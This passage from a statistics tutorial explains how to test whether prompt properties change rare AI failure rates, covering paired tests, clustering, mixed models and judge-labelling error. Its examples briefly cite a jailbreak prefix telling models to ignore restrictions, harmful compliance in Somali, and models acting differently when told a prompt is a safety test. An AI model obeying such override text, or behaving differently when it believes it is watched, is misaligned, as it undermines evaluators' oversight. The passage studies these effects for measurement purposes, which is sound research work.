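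Pairing controls for content, but it does not make failures more common. With failure rates of 1.5% and 0.375%, 400 pairs would produce about six failures in one version and one or two in the other. The number of discordant pairs cannot exceed the number of failures, so a study of rare failures may still need thousands of pairs.

#### Pairs found in logs

An evaluator who cannot rewrite prompts might instead search logs for pairs of similar prompts. The test then assumes that, if there is no association, either prompt in a discordant pair (one where only one prompt fails) was equally likely to have the property. This may be false if the prompts differ in some way that nobody recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) describes how to check how much such a difference would matter. Suppose a hidden feature could make the odds of having the property up to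 Γ times as high for one prompt in a pair as for the other. In the worst case, a discordant pair would favour an association with probability Γ/(1 + Γ), even if there were none. If all six of six discordant pairs favour an association, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)⁶, or 0.016, without a hidden feature. With Γ = 2, it could be as high as (2/3)⁶, or 0.088.

### Which version of McNemar's test to use

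Suppose five pairs are discordant and the prompt with the property fails in all of them. The exact test doubles the chance of five heads in five fair coin tosses, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed result, (1/2)⁵, from that value, which gives p = 0.031. McNemar's original test gives χ² = 5 and p = 0.025, or p = 0.074 with a continuity correction. With so few discordant pairs, the choice of test can decide whether the result is significant.

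*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on small sets of the same audio clips. Intervals that ignored the pairing flagged seven of 48 comparisons, but only two passed the exact test, both with splits of eight to none. Some of the rest had five discordant clips that all favoured the same judge, which is significant under the mid-p version of the test but can never be under the exact version.

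Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The scenarios covered 10 to 100 pairs, success rates from 0% to 100%, and five degrees of similarity within pairs. They calculated false alarm rates by adding up the probabilities of all possible outcomes instead of drawing random samples, so the rates contain no simulation error. The fifth version is an exact unconditional test, which lets the number of discordant pairs vary, much as Barnard's test lets the number of refusals vary. The last column shows the average number of pairs, over several settings, that each version needs for 80% power when the two success rates differ by 25 percentage points.

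| Version | Average false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Original with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The original version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much, while the mid-p version stayed within 5% in all of them. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p or unconditional version for any study, and the original if small but frequent excesses are acceptable. They advise against using the exact version or the continuity correction.

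Their scenarios include at most 100 pairs, but the comparison also applies to larger studies of rare failures because the tests depend mainly on the number of discordant pairs. With an average of eight discordant pairs per study, the mid-p version has a false alarm rate of about 3.7% and the exact version about 1.8%.

There is still a good case for the exact test, because the mid-p version limits false alarms only on average, as it does with independent groups. The mid-p version's false alarm rate is 6.25% among studies with exactly five discordant pairs and 7.0% among those with exactly eight. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the exact test is also the natural one for an experiment that randomly assigns a treatment within each pair, for the same reason that Fisher's test suits a randomly assigned property.

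The exact test also avoids several problems that affect Fisher's test. Fay proves that the different definitions of a two-sided p-value all agree for the exact test, because a fair coin is symmetric. In his example, with nine discordant pairs in one direction and two in the other, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.02 to 1.07, includes 1. *Confidence Intervals for Difference in Proportions for Matched Pairs* (Fay and Lumbard, 2020) provides compatible intervals for the risk difference. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) proves that one more discordant pair in the direction of interest always lowers the one-sided p-value, whereas an extra failure can weaken a result in some tests for independent groups.

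For most evaluations of rare failures, the mid-p version is the better default because the exact test loses much of its power when data are scarce. The exact test is preferable when a false alarm would do serious harm, or when the evaluator needs a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate given the number of discordant pairs observed. Reporting s and t lets readers calculate every version.

### Rewrites that change more than the property

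McNemar's test can show that two versions of a prompt lead to different outcomes, but attributing the difference to the property requires that the rewrite changed nothing else that affects the outcome. Three studies from 2026 show how hard it is to meet this requirement, even when the difference is beyond doubt.

#### English and Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Refusing was the correct response, so any other response counts as a failure.

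| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refused only in English | Refused only in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 82 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 73 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The largest of the four exact p-values is 1.8 × 10⁻¹², so chance is an implausible explanation. But most of the Somali failures were unclear responses, meaning they were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Llama gave 81 unclear responses in Somali and complied with 12 harmful prompts. Aya complied with fewer harmful prompts in Somali (4) than in English (17), so it would look safer in Somali if only compliance counted as a failure.

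The effect is much smaller when counting only compliance. Llama and Gemma complied with none of the English prompts, so all of their Somali compliances are discordant pairs in the same direction. Llama has 12 such pairs (exact p = 0.0005) and Gemma has 10 (p = 0.002). Dahir found that nine of Gemma's ten compliances were coherent passages of Somali, but none of Llama's were.

Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other three models each answered at most 2% helpfully. Dahir calls competence in Somali a confounder, but it is better described as part of how the language affects refusals. A Somali speaker does get fewer refusals, whatever the reason. The lower refusal rate is much weaker evidence that the models' safety training fails to carry over to Somali, since a model that cannot understand a request cannot recognize that it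 is harmful.

Translation introduces other differences. Dahir wrote or checked all the translations alone, and also checked the labels, so no second speaker could catch a prompt whose meaning had shifted. The English prompts come from two widely used public test sets that the models may have seen in training, but the models almost certainly never saw the Somali versions. The standing instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" was always in English, so it matched the prompt's language only in the English version of each pair. A second translator, newly written prompts and a Somali instruction would each address one of these problems.

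#### Legal-authority prefixes

Adding a sentence avoids translation, but makes the prompt longer and changes its context. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) sent four small models 1,000 benign but harmful-looking prompts from OR-Bench, a public test set. They sent each prompt without a prefix and with each of three prefixes. One prefix described the user as a defence lawyer, another described the user as counsel at a national supreme court, and the third was a "jailbreak", an instruction to ignore the model's usual restrictions.

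| Model | No prefix | Lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

For the first three models, both legal prefixes increased refusals significantly in one-sided exact McNemar tests, after Holm's correction for 20 tests. The main text describes Qwen's shifts as non-significant, but the appendix marks the lawyer prefix as significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.045. A two-sided test would double that to 0.09.

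Kucherenko and colleagues publish the discordant counts with their code, while the paper gives the rates and p-values. The rates determine only the difference between s and t, which is about 16 prompts for Qwen with the lawyer prefix. Working back from the corrected p-value suggests that the prefix turned roughly 27 answers into refusals and 11 refusals into answers. A split of 16 to none would have given the same difference but much stronger evidence.

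Comparing prompts with and without the prefix cannot show that the claim of legal authority matters, because any added sentence might make a model more cautious. The jailbreak prefix did not increase Gemma's refusals, which is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers also tried paraphrases of similar length on one category of prompts, and refusals stayed well above the level without a prefix. The paraphrases barely changed Llama's counts (11 and 12 refusals out of 200 for the lawyer) but raised Apertus's from 34 to 57. Since paraphrases only test whether the exact wording matters, a prefix of the same length about an unrelated job, such as gardening, would be needed to test the effect of the legal role.

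A claim to work for a supreme court may also look suspicious before a question about violence or sex that no court would ask. Kucherenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments, where the role fits the task. The prefix raised Llama's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%, so a mismatch between role and question cannot fully explain the effect on that model. Gemma refused at most 0.5% of the English paragraphs with or without the prefix.

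The effect also varied with language. On the OR-Bench prompts, the supreme-court prefix raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. Both prompts in each pair are in the same language, so translation quality alone cannot cause the increase within a language. It could contribute to the difference between French and German, because the researchers machine-translated both the prompts and the prefixes.

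#### Attaching a blank image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to each prompt without changing its text. On 100 borderline but benign prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. The researchers then tested five open models.

| Model | Refused without image | Refused with image | Refused only with image | Refused only without |
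|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 83% | 32 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 13% | 10 | 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 55% | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% | 37% | 7 | 7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% | 3% | 3 | 4 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the odds ratio is infinite when calculated from the discordant pairs and 4.7 when calculated from the two overall refusal rates. The second calculation mixes prompts that the model refuses either way with prompts near its refusal threshold. The risk difference is 32 percentage points by either calculation and is easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 37% of prompts in both versions, yet 14 prompts changed outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that the commercial models' responses varied even at settings meant to remove randomness, so they collected both versions of every pair in the same session.

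The same study includes a real example in which all five discordant pairs went in the same direction. On harmful prompts, the blank image reduced GPT-4o-mini's harmful answers from six in 100 to one in 100. The researchers used the exact test and treated the result as non-significant, but it would be significant under the mid-p test.

A blank image adds no information about the request, but it makes the input longer. To test whether length was the cause, the researchers padded the text for Qwen3-VL-8B with irrelevant sentences. With about 2,300 extra tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes), the model refused 54% of prompts, the same as without padding. With an image of equal length instead, it refused 86%. Of the 34 prompts refused in only one of these two versions, 33 were refused with the image. Mentioning an image did not explain the effect either. When both versions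 of a prompt mentioned an image, attaching it still raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, and no prompt was refused only without the image.

Attaching a file also changes how the provider prepares the input, how the software formats the request, whether the model runs its image-processing component, and how many image tokens it receives. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes in the commercial models, so they attribute the overall effect to the attachment interface as a whole. Developers can use this result to judge whether users who attach pictures will face more refusals, but researchers can't use it to explain why.

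Changing the text alone was enough to change how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused. With no image attached, it refused 14% of the prompts. Adding a standing instruction to respond to the text of the request raised the rate to 24%, and adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised it to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference, with 12 prompts changing to refusals and 13 changing to answers.

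## Repeated runs and prompts built from the same template

Most of the tests above assume that each response comes from a separate prompt, but evaluators often run each prompt many times or fill one template with different details. Suppose the 2,000 responses in the running example came from 100 prompts run 20 times each, 20 of those prompts had the property, and all six refusals in each group came from a single prompt. Then one of the 20 prompts with the property produced refusals, compared with one of the 80 without it. If the property made no difference, at least one of the two refused prompts would be among the 20 about 36% of the time. The refusal rate is still four times as high with the property, but that difference is no longer evidence of an association.

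### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Responses that resemble each other because they share a prompt, template or task form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong the resemblance is:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

ρ is also the correlation between two responses from the same cluster. When failures are rare, it is roughly the chance that one fails given that the other did. In the example, each refusal shares its prompt with 19 other responses, five of which are also refusals, so ρ is about 5/19, or 0.26.

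If each response has variance σ², the total number of failures in m responses to one prompt has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Here it is 1 + 19 × 5/19 = 6. Dividing the 2,000 responses by 6 gives an effective sample size of about 333, and dividing the twelve refusals by 6 gives two, which matches the number of refused prompts. Dividing Pearson's statistic by 6 reduces it from 6.79 to 1.13 and raises the two-sided p-value from 0.009 to 0.29.

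Design effects this large occur in real evaluations. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions five times each, such as who the best estate agent in a city is, and recorded whether they named a person. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses contained about as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, initially treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. The design effect was 5.15, so accounting for clustering would have made the intervals about 2.3 times as wide.

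Extra runs of the same prompts soon add little information. In the example, 20 runs of a prompt give as much information as 3.3 independent responses, and no number of runs could give more than 1/ρ, or 3.8, responses' worth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to AI judges that rate the same answer repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

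The design effect applies when each prompt either has the property or lacks it. If the evaluator runs every prompt both with and without an added phrase, clustering makes the comparison more precise, because the prompt's riskiness cancels out. When all responses to a prompt are equally correlated, the variance of the difference between the two versions is 1 − ρ times what it would be for independent responses. *The Granularity Gap* compared three generations of models on the same prompts, and its test statistic fell only from 294 to 243 when the researchers switched to a test that matched responses by prompt, whereas dividing by the design effect would have reduced it to 57.

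### These prompts or all prompts of the kind

Whether clustering matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from performance on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). The same distinction applies to failure rates. In the example, the observed risk difference is 1.125 percentage points, but its uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to.

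| What could have turned out differently | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same 100 prompts | 0.54 | 0.1 to 2.2 |
| 2,000 independent responses | 0.63 | −0.1 to 2.4 |
| New prompts and new runs | 1.55 | −1.9 to 4.2 |

These intervals are rough because only two prompts produced refusals. The first interval suggests that rerunning the same prompts would probably show a gap again, since one risky prompt makes up a larger share of 20 prompts than of 80. That may matter to a developer who reruns a fixed test set after every update. Evaluators usually want to know whether the property matters for other prompts, and a repeated gap would not be evidence that it does.

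NIST found the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly only in benchmark accuracy.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats every run as an independent trial and warns that this may understate uncertainty if runs are correlated. Assuming independence is reasonable for repeated runs of one fixed prompt, but it becomes a serious problem when an evaluator pools runs of several prompts to make a claim about prompts in general.

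The distinction also matters when nothing fails. If none of the 2,000 responses were refusals, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the average refusal rate for these 100 prompts at 0.15%. But the evaluator tried only 100 prompts, so the model could still always refuse up to 3% of similar prompts. A design effect can't correct for this, because the evaluator can't estimate ρ without any failures.

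### Choosing the clusters

Clusters are often larger than a single prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one cluster, which reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one analysis. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) automatically groups prompts with similar meanings and concludes that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent prompts than their size suggests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), accounting for clustering by 14 subject categories raised the number of questions needed to separate two closely ranked models from 432 to 13,621.

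*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the principle that the choice of clusters should depend on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment. Suppose an evaluator writes ten templates and fills each with ten drug names, making 100 prompts. If the property being studied, such as a formal tone, belongs to the template, the study has only ten independent units. If the property belongs to the drug, the evaluator can compare drugs within each template.

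If all prompts with the property come from one template, an analysis cannot separate the property's effect from the template's. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that draw each category of question from a single source. No analysis of such a sample can estimate how much sources vary.

### One result per prompt

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number. The evaluator can record whether any run failed and apply Fisher's test, which gives the one-sided p-value of 0.36 above. This requires the same number of runs per prompt in both groups. The evaluator can instead use each prompt's failure rate, which preserves the original comparison of average failure rates.

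The shuffling test described earlier for repeated runs works well with these rates because it keeps all 20 responses to a prompt together. In the example, it also gives a p-value of 0.36. Shuffling the labels of individual responses would give the same misleading p-value as the original Fisher's test, 0.019.

The shuffling test takes account of how often each prompt failed, not just whether it ever did. If the refused prompt with the property had produced 18 refusals and the one without it two, the p-value would be 0.20, because shuffling would put the prompt with 18 refusals among the 20 prompts with the property a fifth of the time.

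Neither approach can make up for a lack of refused prompts. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.20 with one refused prompt, 0.038 with two, and 0.007 with three. Shuffling the labels is still the best default when only a few prompts produce failures, because its false alarm rate does not depend on an approximation. It requires the labels to be interchangeable when the property has no effect, so an evaluator worried about topic as a confounder should shuffle them within topics.

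### Cluster-robust standard errors

An evaluator who needs an interval can keep all the responses and correct the standard error. A cluster-robust standard error adds up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. For a group of n responses with failure rate p̂, the variance of the rate is

Σ(Fⱼ − mⱼp̂)² / n²,

where Fⱼ is the number of failures in the mⱼ responses to prompt j. Among the 20 prompts with the property, the refused prompt has 5.7 more refusals than expected and each of the others has 0.3 fewer. The standard error is therefore 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for independent responses. The odds ratio is still 4.05, but its 95% interval widens from 1.3–12.6 to about 0.26–64.

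These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a standard minimum and reports that tests with a stated level of 5% have false alarm rates of 8–12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. One remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of all the errors in randomly chosen clusters and recalculates the test statistic. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which treated its 22 tasks as clusters, this raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The increase did not change the conclusion, but it might have if the result had been borderline.

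Another remedy is to reduce the effective sample size further. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, multiplies it by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding cutoff of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 20 clusters, t is 2.09 and the factor is 0.88. The 400 responses with the property then count as about 58 independent ones, and the Wilson interval for their refusal rate widens from 0.69–3.2% to 0.2–8.7%.

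Anglin tested these corrections in simulations with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts. With 20 people, correcting only for the design effect gave 93.0% coverage for a simplified Wilson interval, and adding the t correction raised this to 94.7%. A bootstrap that resampled people, keeping each person's texts together, had coverage below 90% with fewer than 20 people. The average failure rate in these simulations was 10%, so they don't show how well the corrections work at 1%.

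Rare failures cause a different problem for the bootstrap. If an evaluator resamples the 20 prompts with the property, 36% of the resamples leave out the only one that was refused. If the evaluator resamples both groups, about 59% of the resamples leave out at least one of the two refused prompts, which makes the odds ratio zero, infinite or undefined.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 prompts to test whether framing a prompt as an evaluation affected two versions of a model differently. For refusals, the bootstrap p-value (0.062) was close to the usual p-value (0.050). For harmful responses, the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, even though 99.5% of resamples showed an effect in the same direction. The researchers attribute this mismatch to unreliable standard errors for rare events.

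### Generalized estimating equations and refusals in Indic languages

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) extend cluster-robust methods to regressions with several properties. The analyst specifies a rough pattern of correlation within clusters, and GEE uses it to weight the responses. The standard errors are cluster-robust, so they remain valid in large samples even if that pattern is wrong. Like ordinary logistic regression, GEE estimates how the odds of failure differ on average across prompts. In the running example, it gives the same odds ratio and interval as the cluster-robust calculation. It also has the same weakness with few clusters, and the odds ratio still has no finite estimate if a cell is empty.

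Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used GEE to study refusals in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in all six languages, with each of five introductions. The plainest introduction told the model only that it was a helpful AI assistant, and the most explicit added that the conversation was a safety test. Each original prompt therefore produced 120 responses, for a total of 47,880. The researchers grouped the responses by original prompt and assumed that all pairs of responses within a group were equally correlated. The estimated correlation was 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones.

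All four models refused benign prompts more often in every Indic language than in English. The 20 odds ratios ranged from 2.65 to 19.15, and all remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With the plain introduction, the average refusal rate was 6.9% in the Indic languages and about 1.6% in English. Translation may contribute to this gap, as it may in the Somali study.

The direction of the difference is clear, but Garg and colleagues describe the odds ratios as imprecise because the models rarely refused benign English prompts. The largest odds ratio, for Gemma-3-27B in Kannada, has a 95% interval of 7.7 to 48. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of about 11 to 32. Of Gemma's 1,000 responses to benign English prompts, 15 were refusals, but the published counts imply that these came from at most five prompts. Five independent English refusals would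 produce an interval close to the wider one.

Pooling results across models can also hide opposite effects. For harmful prompts, the pooled odds ratio for Kannada relative to English was 0.97, which suggests no difference, but the ratio was 5.31 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen3-32B. Clustering by prompt lets the researchers generalize to similar prompts but not to other models, since they tested only four.

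### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the effect within a prompt instead of the average over prompts. It gives each prompt its own baseline:

ln[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + uⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if prompt j has the property and 0 if not, and uⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Here e^β₁ is the odds ratio for adding the property to a prompt with a given baseline.

The two kinds of odds ratio can differ greatly when a few prompts cause most of the failures. Suppose that without the property, one prompt in ten has a 50% chance of being refused and the rest have a 0.1% chance. If the property quadruples the odds for every prompt, these chances rise to 80% and 0.4%. The average refusal rate rises from 5.1% to 8.4%, so the odds ratio for the averages is only 1.7. The within-prompt ratio of 4 describes the effect of rewriting a given prompt to add the property, while 1.7 describes the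 change in the average refusal rate across all prompts.

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what statistical assumptions they make. They demonstrate mixed models on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed model's assumptions hold, the intervals for generalized accuracy are narrower than those from simple averages.

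Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies. They answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions. An evaluator could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add prompts or runs.

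NIST's demonstrations concern accuracy, and its account of the report mentions no test on rare outcomes. In the running example, 98 of the 100 prompts have no refusals, so the data provide little information about how low their baselines are or whether the baselines follow a normal distribution. The property also never varies within a prompt, so the estimated within-prompt effect depends heavily on the assumption that the baselines are normally distributed. With few clusters, the spread of the baselines is hard to estimate even when failures are common.

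### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model adds priors for the average failure rate, the property's effect and the spread between clusters. Its partial pooling moves estimates for clusters with little data towards the overall average. The model can estimate a within-prompt effect directly or average its predictions over prompts to compare overall failure rates.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach for evaluations with nested or scarce data and provide software for it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average and the hierarchical estimate of overall performance are both valid here, but they measure different things. The simple average would mostly reflect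 the more numerous reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate falls midway between the two success rates.

A second example compared two models on four benchmarks. The hierarchical analysis found clear differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests did. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page reports that such differences disappeared, but the intervals in the paper do not overlap.

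The third example is the most relevant to clustered failures. Four models attempted up to 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, about ten times each, and most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success probability from a beta distribution. If that distribution has parameters pφ and (1 − p)φ, the intraclass correlation is 1/(φ + 1), so a small φ means attempts at the same task usually have the same result. This model predicted the data better than one without the extra variation between tasks.

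None of these examples tests a rare outcome, and their priors would need to change for one. In the first example, the prior for overall performance centres on 50%, and 1% is about four standard deviations away. With only a few failures, such a prior would pull the estimated failure rate upwards. Bowyer and colleagues found that a hierarchical model gave the best intervals for grouped questions, but they did little testing at failure rates below 1%.

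Luettgau and colleagues advise checking, before fitting a model, what data its priors would predict, which should reveal this mismatch. For rare refusals, an evaluator could centre the prior for the baseline on a plausible low rate and the prior for the property's effect on zero. If only two prompts produce refusals, the answer will still depend on the prior for how much prompts vary, so the evaluator should report results for several choices of that prior.

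## Errors in labelling refusals and failures

The tests and intervals so far assume that the four counts in the table are correct. But those counts depend on a person or program labelling each of the 2,000 responses as a refusal or an answer. A method that mislabels 1% of responses would make about 20 mistakes in the running example, which has only 12 refusals.

### Keyword rules, judge models and people

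*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing AI applications, lists three automatic methods for detecting refusals. A keyword rule searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". A classifier is a model trained to recognize refusals. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that the evaluator asks whether a response is a refusal. People can also read the responses, but this is slow, so evaluators often use human labels only to check an automatic method.

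*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared some of these methods on responses to the 450 *XSTEST* prompts. Among responses that the human annotators labelled unanimously, a keyword rule matched their label on 90.0% and a classifier called WildGuard matched it on 96.3%. Each pair of annotators agreed on 89.7–95.3% of responses, and the examples they disagreed on were partial answers.

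An error rate of 3.7% may be tolerable on a test set where refusals are common, but it is six times the refusal rate in the running example. Overall agreement also combines two kinds of error that have very different effects. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the method flags as refusals. The false positive rate is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. (Many papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

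Judges differ in which error they make more often. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a person checked 100 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to label. The person disagreed with the judges on eight, and seven of those were false positives among the 66 responses the judges had flagged as refusals. Three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, instead missed more violations than they wrongly flagged.

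### Why false positives dominate when failures are rare

If the true refusal rate is p, the sensitivity is s and the false positive rate is f, the judge flags a share

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

of responses. Suppose that s is 95% and f is 1% in both groups of the running example. On average, the evaluator would see these counts:

| | With the property | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals flagged | 5.7 | 5.7 |
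| Answers wrongly flagged | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| Total flagged | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Share of responses flagged | 2.41% | 1.35% |

The risk ratio falls from 4.0 to 1.8, and only 36% of the flagged responses are real refusals. The risk difference barely changes, from 1.125 to 1.06 percentage points, because false positives add about one point to both rates. In general, if the judge has the same sensitivity s and false-positive rate f in both groups, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true difference.

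These errors therefore weaken an association but cannot create one. They reduce the power of a significance test without raising its false alarm rate. A typical result would be 10 flags among the 400 prompts and 22 among the 1,600, which gives a one-sided Fisher p-value of about 0.09 instead of 0.019. With equal groups, a study would need about 2,600 prompts per group instead of 1,150 to reach 80% power.

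Missed refusals distort the risk ratio less than false positives do. If the judge had no false positives but caught only half of the refusals in each group, both measured rates would halve and the risk ratio would still be 4.0.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content for policy violations. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are wrong. The Pinterest team therefore writes the model's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

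### When the judge's errors depend on the property

A judge whose error rates differ between prompts with and without the property can create a false association. Suppose the true refusal rate is 0.4% and the judge's sensitivity is 95% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 2% with the property and 0.5% without it. The judge then flags 2.37% of responses to prompts with the property and 0.88% of responses to prompts without it, a risk ratio of 2.7.

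With 400 prompts in one group and 1,600 in the other, a typical result would be 9 and 14 flags, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. With ten times as many prompts, the p-value would be far below one in a million, so collecting more data makes the false association more convincing. An exact test does not protect against this error, because the judge does flag one group more often.

Language is a plausible cause of such differences. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared judge models with human annotators on whether responses complied or refused. Agreement was typically above 85%, but lower and more variable for Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that used judges in several languages, and some of these studies never checked the judge against people in the language they studied. *AfriGuard*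 (2026) reports that two automatic evaluators gave different refusal rates for African languages, possibly because one cut off long inputs.

A prompt's topic can also cause labelling errors. A keyword rule that looks for "I'm sorry" will flag sympathetic replies to prompts about bereavement as refusals. A judge model may also refuse to label sensitive material. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter blocked a disproportionate share of the responses that violated human rights, leaving those responses unlabelled.

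#### A judge with high overall accuracy

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured how labelling errors affect a comparison between prompts. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about them. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 score was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. These rates are imprecise because each condition had only 20 to 38 responses without unsupported claims, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

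A second sample gives clearer evidence because it covered the same 300 combinations of model and question in every condition compared. When the scorer labelled the responses, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so this is a difference between two automatic methods, and the study doesn't show how far either is from human judgment.

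Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on labels from biased judges in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often treat a value above 0.8 as almost perfect. In one setting with yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, tests at the 5% level found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. High agreement with people is therefore not enough to justify testing the judge's labels directly.

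### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. It solves the formula for q to recover the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the diluted example, this gives (2.41 − 1)/0.94 = 1.5% with the property and (1.3525 − 1)/0.94 = 0.375% without it, which restores the risk ratio of 4.0. In the example with unequal false positive rates, using each group's own rate gives 0.4% in both groups.

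*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. If a labeller flags 95% of real refusals and 1% of other responses, a 1% limit on real refusals becomes a 1.94% limit on flagged responses.

#### One calibration set for two groups

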